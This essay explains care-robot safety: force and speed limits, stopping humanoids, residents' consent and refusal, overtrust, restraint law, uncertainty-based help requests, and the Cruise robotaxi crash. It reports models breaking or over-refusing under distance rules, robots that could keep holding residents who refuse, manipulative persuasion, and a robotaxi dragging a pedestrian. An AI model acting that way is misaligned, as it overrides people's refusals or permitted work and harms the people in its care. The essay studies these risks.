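1. Treat the moving part of the robot as one mass (m_R), the body part as another (m_H), and the flesh between them as a spring with stiffness k.
2. When the robot hits the body part at speed v, the flesh compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment it has absorbed an energy of ½μv². Here μ is the "reduced mass", which equals (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H).
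3. A spring that is pushing back with force F holds an energy of F² ÷ 2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the highest permitted force, gives the speed limit:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

The permitted forces come mainly from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. Those tests used slow, sustained pressure, and the specification allows at least twice as much force for contacts shorter than half a second.

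*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the values for each part of the body. For the chest, the sustained limit is 140 newtons (N), and the limit for a brief impact is twice that, 280 N. The chest's stiffness is 25,000 N/m and its effective mass is 40 kg. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load, so an arm with 8 kg of moving parts that carries 1 kg counts as 5 kg. The reduced mass of the arm and chest is then 4.44 kg, and the robot may hit the chest at up to 280 ÷ √(4.44 × 25,000), or about 0.84 m/s. A robot with 60 kg of moving parts and a 10 kg load counts as 40 kg, which lowers the limit to about 0.40 m/s.

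These limits assume that the body part can move away when the robot hits it. A resident leaning back in an armchair with her arm on the armrest may not be able to move hers. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's speed calculation doesn't explicitly cover this case, and recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, so that μ equals the robot's own mass. Applying both versions to the listed values, with double force for brief contact, gives these limits in metres per second:

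| Body part | Free, 5 kg robot | Free, 40 kg robot | Trapped, 5 kg robot | Trapped, 40 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Forearm | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Hand | 1.40 | 1.33 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Trapping the chest makes little difference when the robot is light, because the chest already counts as heavy. The effect is much greater for a hand, which counts as only 0.6 kg and normally reduces the impact by moving. A heavy robot allowed to approach a free hand at 1.33 m/s would have to slow to 0.16 m/s if the hand was resting on something hard. If the robot then kept pressing for more than half a second, the lower limit for sustained contact would apply.

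The numbers are approximate. They describe healthy adults, and a woman of 88 with thin skin and brittle bones may bruise or break a bone at a force that a younger volunteer would barely call painful. The specification states that its data are limited and may need revision. The published forces are typically for contact over no more than 1 cm², and the permitted speed rises in proportion to the area, so a padded palm may move faster than a bare fingertip. A robot holding a razor or a fork would need a much lower limit.

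The estimate of the robot's mass is also rough. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi consider the half-the-mass rule cautious, and propose controlling the arm so it behaves like a lighter one and can move faster. Zanella and colleagues agree that the rule is often too cautious, but warn that in some arm positions the true effective mass is higher than the rule assumes. In those positions, the calculated speed would be too high.

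### Safety-rated functions

A speed limit protects the resident only if the robot keeps to it when something breaks. Engineers therefore distinguish ordinary features from safety-rated functions. A safety-rated function is a protective function, such as an emergency stop, that has been shown to fail dangerously no more often than a standard allows. A failure is dangerous if the function doesn't work when someone needs it, for example if a care assistant presses the emergency stop and nothing happens. An emergency stop that halts the robot for no reason is a nuisance but not a dangerous failure.

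The standard ISO 13849-1 grades such functions from performance level a to level e. Level d permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and level e less than one per ten million, or roughly one in 1,100 years of continuous running. ISO 10218 has long asked for level d for many of a robot's safety functions. (Whether a manufacturer must meet such a level is a matter for machinery law, which changes in the EU in January 2027.)

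To claim a level, engineers have to consider whether the whole chain from sensor to motor has a backup channel, how long its parts last, what share of dangerous faults it detects by itself, and whether one cause could disable both channels. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery as an example. Its button, controller and power switches have a combined rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 136 million hours.

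No planning model is nearly as reliable as level d requires. In Rachman and colleagues' example, a robot makes 100 mistakes a day. If only one in a thousand of those were dangerous, the robot would fail dangerously every ten days, about 4,000 times as often as level d permits. The comparison is loose, because a mistaken movement is a different event from a failed protective stop, but better prompting could not close so large a gap.

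Google's models can detect people who enter the robot's working area and are designed to stop work, but Google DeepMind said of this feature in Gemini Robotics 1.5 that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The newer ER 2 is apparently better at the task, since Hansen and Xu report that it leads on a Human Proximity benchmark. Parada describes its ability to bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close as a key requirement of collaborative safety standards.

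That is true of the behaviour, but the standards also require evidence of how often it fails. The text of the two announcements gives no miss rate or stopping time.

Bajrami and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, tested whether language models obey distance rules. They gave four models control of a humanoid's functions, with written instructions to move at no more than 30% of full speed when a person was within 1 m and to stop when the person was within 0.5 m. Three further rules covered camera failure, low battery and the edge of the workspace. Each session had 100 commands, some of which urged the model to ignore a rule. In the main tests, the models received invented sensor readings as text, and no robot moved.

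Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never or almost never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. When the researchers shortened the conversation history to a summary and the most recent messages, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 violations to 7.2, though it made other errors less often. Only Gemini consistently slowed down near a person, as the rules allowed, while the others often refused to move.

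These are small or old models, and current ones may well do better. But even if a model made no errors on the 1,000 commands it received, that would show only that its true error rate was probably below about 3 in 1,000. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that runtime checks should enforce any limit that a sensor can measure. The model would then handle matters that no simple sensor reading covers, such as not offering someone a tool blade-first.

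### Robots that fall when they lose power

Safety-rated stops traditionally work by cutting the power. When a factory arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place without any working software. But a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, and if it was leaning over a resident, it may fall on her.

The force formula gives some idea of the danger from a fall. At the limit for a brief impact, the flesh of the chest absorbs 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m releases about 470 joules. Only part of that would go into the person underneath, but even 1% would be about three times the 1.6-joule limit.

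A humanoid therefore has to stop by standing still and continuing to balance, which requires working power, sensors and software. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap". They could use established methods to assess everything in their Siemens cell up to the point where the stop signal left the safety controller. The signal then went to an ordinary computer on a Unitree G1 humanoid, and from there to the manufacturer's balancing software. Neither the computer nor the software has an established rate of dangerous failure, so the complete stop has none either.

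Stopping a walking robot also takes time. If the signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can make it fall. The G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, but their longest listed times add up to nearly 1.3 seconds, including the wait before the robot treats its radio link as lost. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in that time, and the robot may be walking towards her.

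When the researchers deliberately broke the connection, the robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a robot with a 10% chance of falling at each stop would still have a better than one-in-four chance of passing all 12.

Standards for such machines are unfinished. ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, but it was still at an early stage in 2025. Even when finished, it would cover only industrial robots. Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards were lagging behind the technology.

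ISO 13482, published in 2014, is closer to the resident's situation because it covers personal care robots, including machines that carry people or help them move. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly. The 2014 edition excludes robots that count as medical devices and robots for military or police use, so it doesn't cover some of the robots that affect people's bodies most.

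A care home can avoid the problem of a robot falling over by choosing one with a wide, heavy base on wheels. The base adds mass, which lowers the speed limit when the whole robot is moving, but a machine that stays upright without power seems a much better choice for leaning over a bed.

### Touching someone on purpose

The force limits come from workplaces where contact is usually an accident. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, tells companies to keep contact between people and force-limited robots to a minimum. A robot that washes, dresses or turns someone cannot limit contact in this way. It may press on several parts of the person's body for minutes, and reducing the force on one part can increase it on another.

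PrioriTouch, a system from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, deals with this conflict. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) began by asking 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability, where they would accept a robot's touch on a drawing of the body divided into 37 regions. For practical help, they preferred contact with their arms, hands and back, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals. They responded to a sketch of a soft, human-shaped robot, so their answers describe what they expected to accept.

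The researchers turned these answers into a comfort limit for each region:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose the region ÷ how often they chose the most popular one)

If a region has a pain limit of 100 N and people chose it half as often as the favourite, its comfort limit is 35 N. The robot then works as follows:

1. It ranks its objectives, such as following the planned wiping path, keeping the force on the stomach low and keeping the force on the shoulder low.
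2. Its controller satisfies the highest-ranked objective first. Lower ones can use only whatever freedom of movement the arm has left.
3. The person says when something is uncomfortable. Software converts "my stomach hurts a bit" into a small reduction in the limit for the stomach.
4. The robot moves its arm away and tries new rankings on a simulated copy of itself and the person.
5. When it has found a ranking that works, it returns and continues washing.

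Because of step 4, the robot makes most of its mistakes on the simulated body. The drawback is a pause that averaged 52 seconds at first and fell to about 30 as the robot learned. That could be a long time for someone lying wet and undressed on a bed.

In simulated bed baths, PrioriTouch exceeded the comfort limits significantly less often than a fixed ranking or a simple rule that reacted to whichever limit the robot had just broken. Eight people then let a robot arm wipe ground coffee off their arms and legs. Seven preferred PrioriTouch to the simple rule, but average ratings on a five-point scale were close for comfort (4.82 against 4.65) and safety (4.65 against 4.59). The gap was larger for how well the robot did the task (3.06 against 2.53), though both scores were mediocre.

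None of the eight participants had a visible mobility limitation, and the researchers asked them to keep still during contact. A human had also created the arm's path in advance by remote control. Madan and colleagues say that dressing people or moving them out of bed would require a robot that plans such paths itself.

A person's verbal feedback is also limited to a large or small decrease or increase in the force on one part of the body, with no option that represents "stop washing me".

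AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care), a humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, attempts heavier work. It weighs about 150 kg and moves on wheels. In a demonstration in early 2025, it leaned over a man lying on his back, put one hand on his knee and the other on his shoulder, and rolled him onto his side. Carers use this movement to change incontinence pads and prevent bedsores. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, expected AIREC to be ready for care homes and hospitals around 2030 and to cost at least 10 million yen (about $67,000 at the time).

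Turning one cooperative man doesn't show that AIREC could safely turn someone who is stiff, in pain or trying to stay where she is. The collision formula also helps little in judging whether it could, because the robot's hands should already be resting on the person before they push. Sustained force matters instead, and the pain thresholds may be a poor guide to how much is safe. Bedsores, for example, can develop from hours of pressure too light to hurt at first.

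A robot can also offer contact and let the person initiate it. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), 24 people aged 68 to 88 walked along a hospital corridor with a wheeled robot. In one condition, the robot held out its arm, asked the participant to put a hand on its wrist, and waited until they did. In others, participants linked arms with the robot, rested a forearm on its arm, or walked beside it without contact.

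The participants showed slightly more physical stress with the robot than before they met it, but they reported feeling safer, more trusting and more comfortable when they held its wrist or rested a forearm on it than when they walked without contact. All were healthy volunteers without cognitive impairment, and an experimenter steered the robot from about 2 m behind, at no more than 0.5 m/s, so the study shows little about frail residents or autonomous robots. Having the resident hold the robot would still suit the lunch case, because the resident can let go.

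### What the limits leave out

Suppose the care-home robot takes the resident's forearm instead, slowly and with a padded hand. She says no and tries to pull away. The sustained limit for a forearm is 160 N, so the robot could hold on with 100 N, roughly the weight of a 10 kg bag, without exceeding it. It could pull her to her feet and walk her to the dining room, and a force recording would show no violation.

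*CALM* (2026), a study of when people stop an approaching humanoid, notes that safety standards address physical hazards but not the point at which a permissible approach becomes unacceptable to the person. That point moved even when nothing changed except how the robot held its arms, so no single distance limit would suit everyone in every encounter.

The standards define what is likely to hurt or injure a person, and any robot that touches people has to avoid it. They do not determine whether a robot may touch someone at all, because neither formula includes a term for that person's consent.

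## What the robot does when the person refuses

The force limits would let the care-home robot keep holding a resident who has told it to let go, so another part of its design has to make it release her. Engineers can treat a refusal as an input, like an obstacle or a low battery, that changes what the robot does next. They then have to decide which behaviour counts as a refusal and how the robot should respond.

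### Six possible responses

The resident may refuse in words, pull her arm away, stiffen, or stay silent and make no move to get up. A stroke or Parkinson's disease can also make an arm rigid, and silence may only mean that she didn't hear. But releasing someone who is safely seated does almost no harm, so the robot should let go at any of these signs and find out afterwards what she meant.

Suppose that she is sitting safely, the robot's hand is on her forearm and she says no. The robot has roughly six options:

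1. Stop. The robot opens its hand and backs away. This ends the contact she objected to, but nobody else knows that she is missing lunch.
2. Wait. It lets go and comes back ten minutes later, when her television programme may have finished. If it waits right next to her chair, she may get up only to be rid of it.
3. Ask. "Does your arm hurt?" or "Would you rather stay here?" can show whether she is refusing lunch or only the grip. If the robot asks ten times, it is wearing her down.
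4. Persuade. It tells her that there is soup, or that a friend has kept her a seat. This is fair if it is true and she can still say no.
5. Call a human. A care assistant can bring a tray, or check whether she has taken insulin and needs to eat soon. This works only if someone is free to come.
6. Continue. The robot keeps its grip and pulls her up. Nothing in this case justifies that, because she is in no danger in her chair and can eat there.

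A sensible robot would let go of the person's arm, ask one question, and tell the care assistant if the answer was still no. It has to let go before asking, because otherwise the person may say yes just to free their arm.

### What people in one nursing home wanted

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) examines a robot with almost the same job. The planned robot would find residents of a Swiss nursing home, remind them of a therapy appointment and walk with them to the therapy room. The participants were 5 residents, 8 caregivers, 5 therapists, 3 relatives and 2 bystanders. The researchers asked interviewees open questions about each of the robot's tasks, then had them pick the three most important of 14 values, such as safety, privacy and autonomy, for each task. They also ran two group discussions, one of which included a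 demonstration with a real robot.

Everyone agreed that the robot should ultimately accept a resident's refusal. But every group except the residents wanted it to encourage her first, because they saw therapy as good for her. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". A therapist explained that staff always try at least twice, then judge from the resident's manner whether another sentence or two might help. The therapist doubted that a robot could make that judgment.

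Staff and therapists also wanted the robot to report refusals so that they could step in. If a resident said no, the robot would stop trying to take her to therapy, but the staff might continue. That seems reasonable, since a human can ask why she refused and make an exception, but it gives her little protection if the person who arrives simply takes her anyway.

Opinions differed more about residents who wanted to walk back to their rooms alone. One caregiver said that some residents can't judge the danger and that safety should come first for them. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and notify staff. This would work in a quiet corridor, but a resident heading for a staircase might fall before anyone came.

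The study covers one home and only five residents, who were presumably well enough to take part in an interview or discussion. The robot would also have guided people rather than gripped them, and residents might want even less encouragement from a machine that was holding their arm.

### What valid consent requires

Consent is valid only if the person has the relevant information, the mental capacity to use it, the freedom to say no, and the power to change her mind later. A robot can undermine any of these. For example, the resident may not know how hard the robot grips, or may believe the staff will be cross if she sends it away.

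*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) examines the conditions of information and freedom, drawing mainly on Canadian law. It argues that social robots mislead people by design, because a friendly face suggests feelings and attention that the machine doesn't have. A robot's appearance may also hide some of its abilities. For instance, it can close its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. Explaining this in advance may not be enough, because people still react socially to a robot even when they know the facts.

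They also worry that a robot's design can remove choices. One of their examples is a robot that can hand someone an object but can't take it back. Similarly, if a care robot could help a resident halfway out of her chair but couldn't lower her again, her consent would mean little once the lift had begun, because she couldn't choose to sit back down.

Berzuk and colleagues conclude that some mismatch between appearance and reality is unavoidable in a social robot. They recommend making the mismatch as transparent as possible and keeping it out of anything that matters to the person's decision. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how often people misunderstand a particular robot. It also gives much more reason to doubt a person's consent than her refusal, because the resident needs to understand something about the robot to agree to be lifted, but she doesn't need to understand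 its software to know that she wants it to let go of her arm.

A resident may have consented in January to a care plan that includes help with walking to meals. Staff can then offer that help, but her consent to the plan doesn't establish that she wants anyone to take her arm in June when her wrist is sore. Survey results also can't establish this. The survey behind PrioriTouch found that people generally accept contact on the arms, which gives a designer a reasonable starting point but not this resident's permission.

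A robot that asked permission before every touch would make a bed bath hard to bear. Good carers ask at the start, say what they are about to do and watch for signs of discomfort, and a robot could do the same. If the person agreed to a wash, that would cover the ordinary touches involved, as long as they could stop the robot at any moment. The robot would ask again before undressing them or moving to a more intimate part of their body.

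### How readily people give in to robots

All of this assumes that people who object to what a robot is doing will say so. Experiments suggest that many won't.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known study, a staged fire at Georgia Tech. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, but for some it went to the wrong room first or drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door participants had come in through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes.

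Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students, in which a hidden researcher controlled the robot. Some volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

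In other studies, people were less willing to follow a robot. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people in the team's earlier virtual tests did not follow a faulty robot, and suggests that real danger may make people more willing to hand over responsibility. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another group's trial in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Wagner worked on the Georgia Tech experiment, so he had no obvious reason to play down its result. Trust in a robot probably depends a good deal on the setting. Several of the Georgia Tech participants mentioned the robot's "Emergency Guide Robot" sign.

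Researchers have also tested whether people obey a robot's orders. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger, who was really an actor. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's place. Science in Poland reports that 20 participants took instructions from the robot and 20 from a human professor, and that 90% of the 40 followed every instruction. Obedience was very high in both groups, but they were too small to reveal a modest difference between robot and human.

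A newer experiment, *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, replicated and extended earlier work, using a boring task instead of shocks. In it, 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human, and people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. In an older study, which Berzuk and colleagues discuss, almost half of the participants kept going at a robot's urging although they knew they could leave at any time. Some said they obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. A resident might likewise give up because arguing with a machine seems pointless.

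None of these experiments involved a robot handling someone's body, and people in a laboratory may really be obeying the researchers who put the robot there. The results are still worrying for care homes, where a resident may likewise go along with a robot because she thinks the staff sent it.

The results also bear on how much a robot should try to persuade people. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite, a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script that matched their cultural background. A care robot with access to a resident's history could adapt its appeals in the same way, and a caregiver in the Swiss study warned against misusing health information in this way. Two relatives in that study wanted the robot to show some authority, but that may not work. In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, a small humanoid changed people's answers more effectively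 when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties.

Persuasion is most dangerous when the resident can't check what the robot tells her. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants tended to follow a home healthcare robot when it contradicted a human's memory, and many did so even when they suspected a malfunction. If the robot told a forgetful resident "You agreed to this at breakfast", she might well believe it. It would be easy to write a rule that protects her by barring the robot from using claims about her past consent to overcome a present refusal.

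### Dementia and the legal tests for restraint

Health workers broadly accept that patients should consent to robotic care, but it is less clear who should decide when a patient cannot. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four kinds of robot to 298 people with experience of or links to healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile, who rated the robots on seven-point scales. A robot that helps patients into bed scored about 0.3 points lower for usefulness than robots that deliver supplies or measure vital signs, and about 0.3 points lower for ethics than devices that help people walk. These differences are small, and its average ethics rating was still around 6 out of 7.

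In their written answers, some participants thought that a machine could spare patients the embarrassment of depending on another person, while others thought being moved by one could take away patients' dignity. Participants in all three countries doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was. One wrote that for a patient with dementia, a family member's consent would be enough. No patients took part, and the participants had only watched videos.

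In England and Wales, that participant would usually be wrong, because under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 relatives cannot consent for an adult just because they are family, although someone with a lasting power of attorney for her welfare may be able to. The law presumes that an adult can decide for herself, even unwisely, and a diagnosis of dementia alone doesn't change that. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of her mind or brain prevents her from doing at least one of four things: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a resident who can't manage her money may still be able to refuse lunch.

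If she can't make the decision, a carer may act in her best interests, which includes considering her wishes and whether something less restrictive would work. Restraint has to pass two further tests:

- The carer must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to her.
- It must be a proportionate response to how likely and how serious that harm is.

Under the Act, restraint means using or threatening force to do something that the person resists, or restricting her freedom of movement whether or not she resists. A robot that kept hold of the resident's arm and pulled would be restraining her. A robot that put her walking frame in a cupboard would quite possibly be restraining her too, even if she never complained. If restrictions amount to depriving her of her liberty, the home needs separate legal authority.

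Pulling her to lunch would almost always fail these tests. A missed meal is rarely serious, and someone can bring her a tray. If she has diabetes and has just taken insulin, missing lunch may put her in serious danger, but bringing her food or a sugary drink is still less restrictive than pulling her to the dining room.

The tests also depend on what a carer reasonably believes, and a robot has no beliefs in that sense. A human would therefore have to form the belief, and it is doubtful that a belief formed at breakfast could justify force at half past twelve, when the resident's condition and reasons for resisting may have changed. This is a strong argument for making the robot, by default, let go when a resident with dementia resists and fetch someone who can assess her, unless she is about to come to serious harm.

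### When overriding a refusal may be right

Letting go can be unsafe, because a resident who pulls away may be falling. Stepping aside can also be wrong, for example when a confused resident is walking towards a busy road.

John Stuart Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is only a risk, Mill thought others should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child or unable to think clearly.

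This reasoning supports catching a resident who is falling and briefly blocking the way of one who doesn't realise she is near a road, but not forcing food or treatment on a resident who understands what she is refusing. English law also lets an adult with capacity refuse life-saving treatment.

Even when a person can't decide for themselves, a robot should use force to override a refusal only if serious harm is imminent and nothing gentler is likely to work in time. It should stop as soon as the danger has passed. It also has to weigh the harm its force may do, since pulling against a frail person who is resisting could cause the fracture it is trying to prevent.

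Detection errors are another reason to keep the exception narrow, because serious danger is rare, as were the threats the patrol robot looked for. If one refusal in 1,000 came from someone in serious danger, a detector with the patrol robot's error rates would lead the care robot to override 9 refusals in 10,000 rightly and about 100 wrongly. A general permission to use force "to prevent serious harm" would therefore mostly affect people who were in no danger. It would be safer to limit the exception to a few events that sensors can measure fairly well, such as a fall in progress.

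Fire is a harder case because the danger is real and a resident may refuse to leave without her handbag. Wagner describes evacuation robots that offer help or, in some situations, "authoritatively" demand that people follow. According to the same article, changes to a building can cause trouble, and in the worst case a robot could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. After what happened at Georgia Tech, it would be unwise to count on people noticing the mistake. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes recent concerns about the legal liability, ethics and technical risks of giving robots authority in emergencies, and favours robots that keep out of people's way.

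In a care home, it seems better for the robot to try to get the resident out without touching her. It could loudly insist that she leave, explain that there is a fire and tell staff which room she is in. Dragging her out would make sense only if the robot had good evidence that the way out was safer than the room and that it could move her without injuring her.

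## How a robot stops or hands the decision to a human

A robot that lets go of the resident and fetches a care assistant has to stop and then pass the decision to someone else. Designers have four main ways of doing this. An emergency stop halts the machine at once. A minimal risk condition is the state an autonomous machine should reach by itself when it cannot continue, usually a stop in a safe place. In a request for help, the robot asks a human to choose its next action. In a remote takeover, a human at a screen starts controlling the robot's movements.

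| Method | Trigger | Delay | What the human sees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses a button, or a safety sensor detects a person | About a second for a walking humanoid | The robot and the person, if the human is in the room | The button is out of reach |
| Minimal risk condition | Software detects a fault or a collision | Several seconds | Often nothing until it is over | The software misjudges the situation |
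| Request for help | The planner finds several plausible actions | Until somebody answers | A question and a list of options | The planner is confident but wrong, so it never asks |
| Remote takeover | The robot calls, or a supervisor notices a problem | Connection time plus human reaction time | Camera images, possibly delayed | The link drops, or the human connects too late |

### Stopping safely

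A columnist in Mint describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. It fell on its back and kept jerking until staff pinned it down and switched it off. She wants every home robot to have a physical switch that cuts power to its motors without relying on Wi-Fi or the robot's own software. Such a switch would have helped in Beijing, where the robot was already on the floor, but cutting the power is not a safe way to stop a humanoid that is still standing.

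Stopping the robot may not free the resident either. If the motors lock when a care assistant presses the stop button, the robot's fingers may stay closed around the resident's forearm. Unless the hand is holding her up, it should normally open when the robot stops, or at least let someone pull it open.

Minimal risk conditions have a similar weakness, since the remaining risk need not be minimal. California's rules for driverless cars describe one as a low-risk condition that the car enters automatically if its driving system fails or a human driver doesn't take over when asked. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the engineering document behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

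Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked faults on five levels. At level 1 the car finished its shift, at level 3 it pulled over, and at level 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. The levels measured how well the car could still drive, not whether moving was safe for someone lying next to it. A care robot that develops a fault while lifting a resident has the same problem. Stopping would leave her half out of her chair, but lowering her requires working motors and sensors.

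### Asking for help by conformal prediction

A robot can also ask before anything goes wrong, if it has a way of measuring its own uncertainty. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that plan with language models. One of their examples is a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of options with a known error rate:

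1. The researchers collect situations like those the robot will meet. They used 400. For each one, a language model proposes four next steps, software adds "an option not listed here", and a human labels the correct answer.
2. The model divides its confidence among the options, and the researchers record how much it gave to the correct one.
3. They choose a target, such as 90%, and set a threshold that the correct answer reached in slightly more than that share of cases. With 400 cases and a 90% target, it must have reached the threshold in at least 361.
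4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option at or above the threshold. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a human.

If ε is the permitted error rate, the guarantee is:

probability that the robot keeps the correct answer ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the resident has just pulled her arm away. The model gives "take her arm" 0.45, "ask again" 0.35 and "wait" 0.20. Two options are above the threshold, so the robot asks the staff. A planner that always chose the highest score would have taken her arm. This one would have done the same if its threshold were 0.40, because only one option would be left.

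The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, although the robot will then ask for help more often. However, new situations must come from the same mix as the labelled ones. If all 400 cases involved calm residents at midday, the guarantee does not cover a frightened resident at night. The 10% error limit is also an average, so the errors could all fall on residents who have trouble speaking.

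To guarantee a rate of task success, Ren and colleagues assume that the human always answers correctly. If the robot asks in 40% of cases and the staff choose wrongly in 5% of those, staff errors affect 2% of all cases, and the guaranteed success rate falls from 90% to 88%.

Even with perfect answers, the guarantee covers whether the robot's action matches the label, not whether the resident consents to it. If managers labelled "take her arm" as correct whenever lunch was ready, a robot could meet its 90% target by taking the arms of people who had refused, and the statistics would still be valid. Labelling "let go" as correct after every refusal would be much better, but the label would still be somebody else's judgment about the resident, and the robot in the example asks the staff rather than her.

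A task with several steps needs a further adjustment. If a robot has a 90% chance of getting each of five steps right, and the errors are independent, it has only a 59% chance of getting all five right (0.9⁵). KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences of steps, using the model's lowest confidence in any correct step of each sequence. In the researchers' experiments, it needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

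*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies this approach to robots that must work out which object someone means. In one version, the robot considers each object separately, acts if the case is clear and otherwise asks. *ENCP* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to robots that follow directions through a building.

If a robot asks too many questions, staff may stop reading them carefully. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) finds that plain conformal prediction can keep so many options that the robot asks unnecessarily. In its method, the model first lists what the human might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and then evaluates the possible actions. With this change, the robot asked less often, and the correct answer was usually still among the options.

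Asking is also difficult when the person is already moving. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) examines how models predict an action from its first moments, and warns that committing to one prediction too early can make a robot unsafe. The VLA controlling the robot's hand may be unable to ask questions, although Hou and colleagues mention other research that trained a VLA to detect a false assumption in its instructions and reply before acting.

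### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, a car drove on with a woman underneath it when it should have waited for help. The most detailed account is an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an engineering analysis by Exponent, a consultancy that Cruise hired.

At about 9:29 p.m., the woman was crossing a road against a "Do Not Walk" signal when she stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi, which had nobody inside, started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

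| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software registers a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while the car is moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel movement and starts a second stop |
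| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with her underneath |

The robotaxi had hit her with its front bumper, but its software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. To locate the collision, it had used tracking data from just before the impact, when the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software treated a side collision as less severe and commanded the car to move to the edge of the road. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error made the software treat its position as unacceptable.

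The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet. Its software never detected that someone was trapped, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Pulling over is usually a sensible default after a minor collision because it gets the car out of traffic. In this case, the car followed that default and dragged an injured person along the road. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

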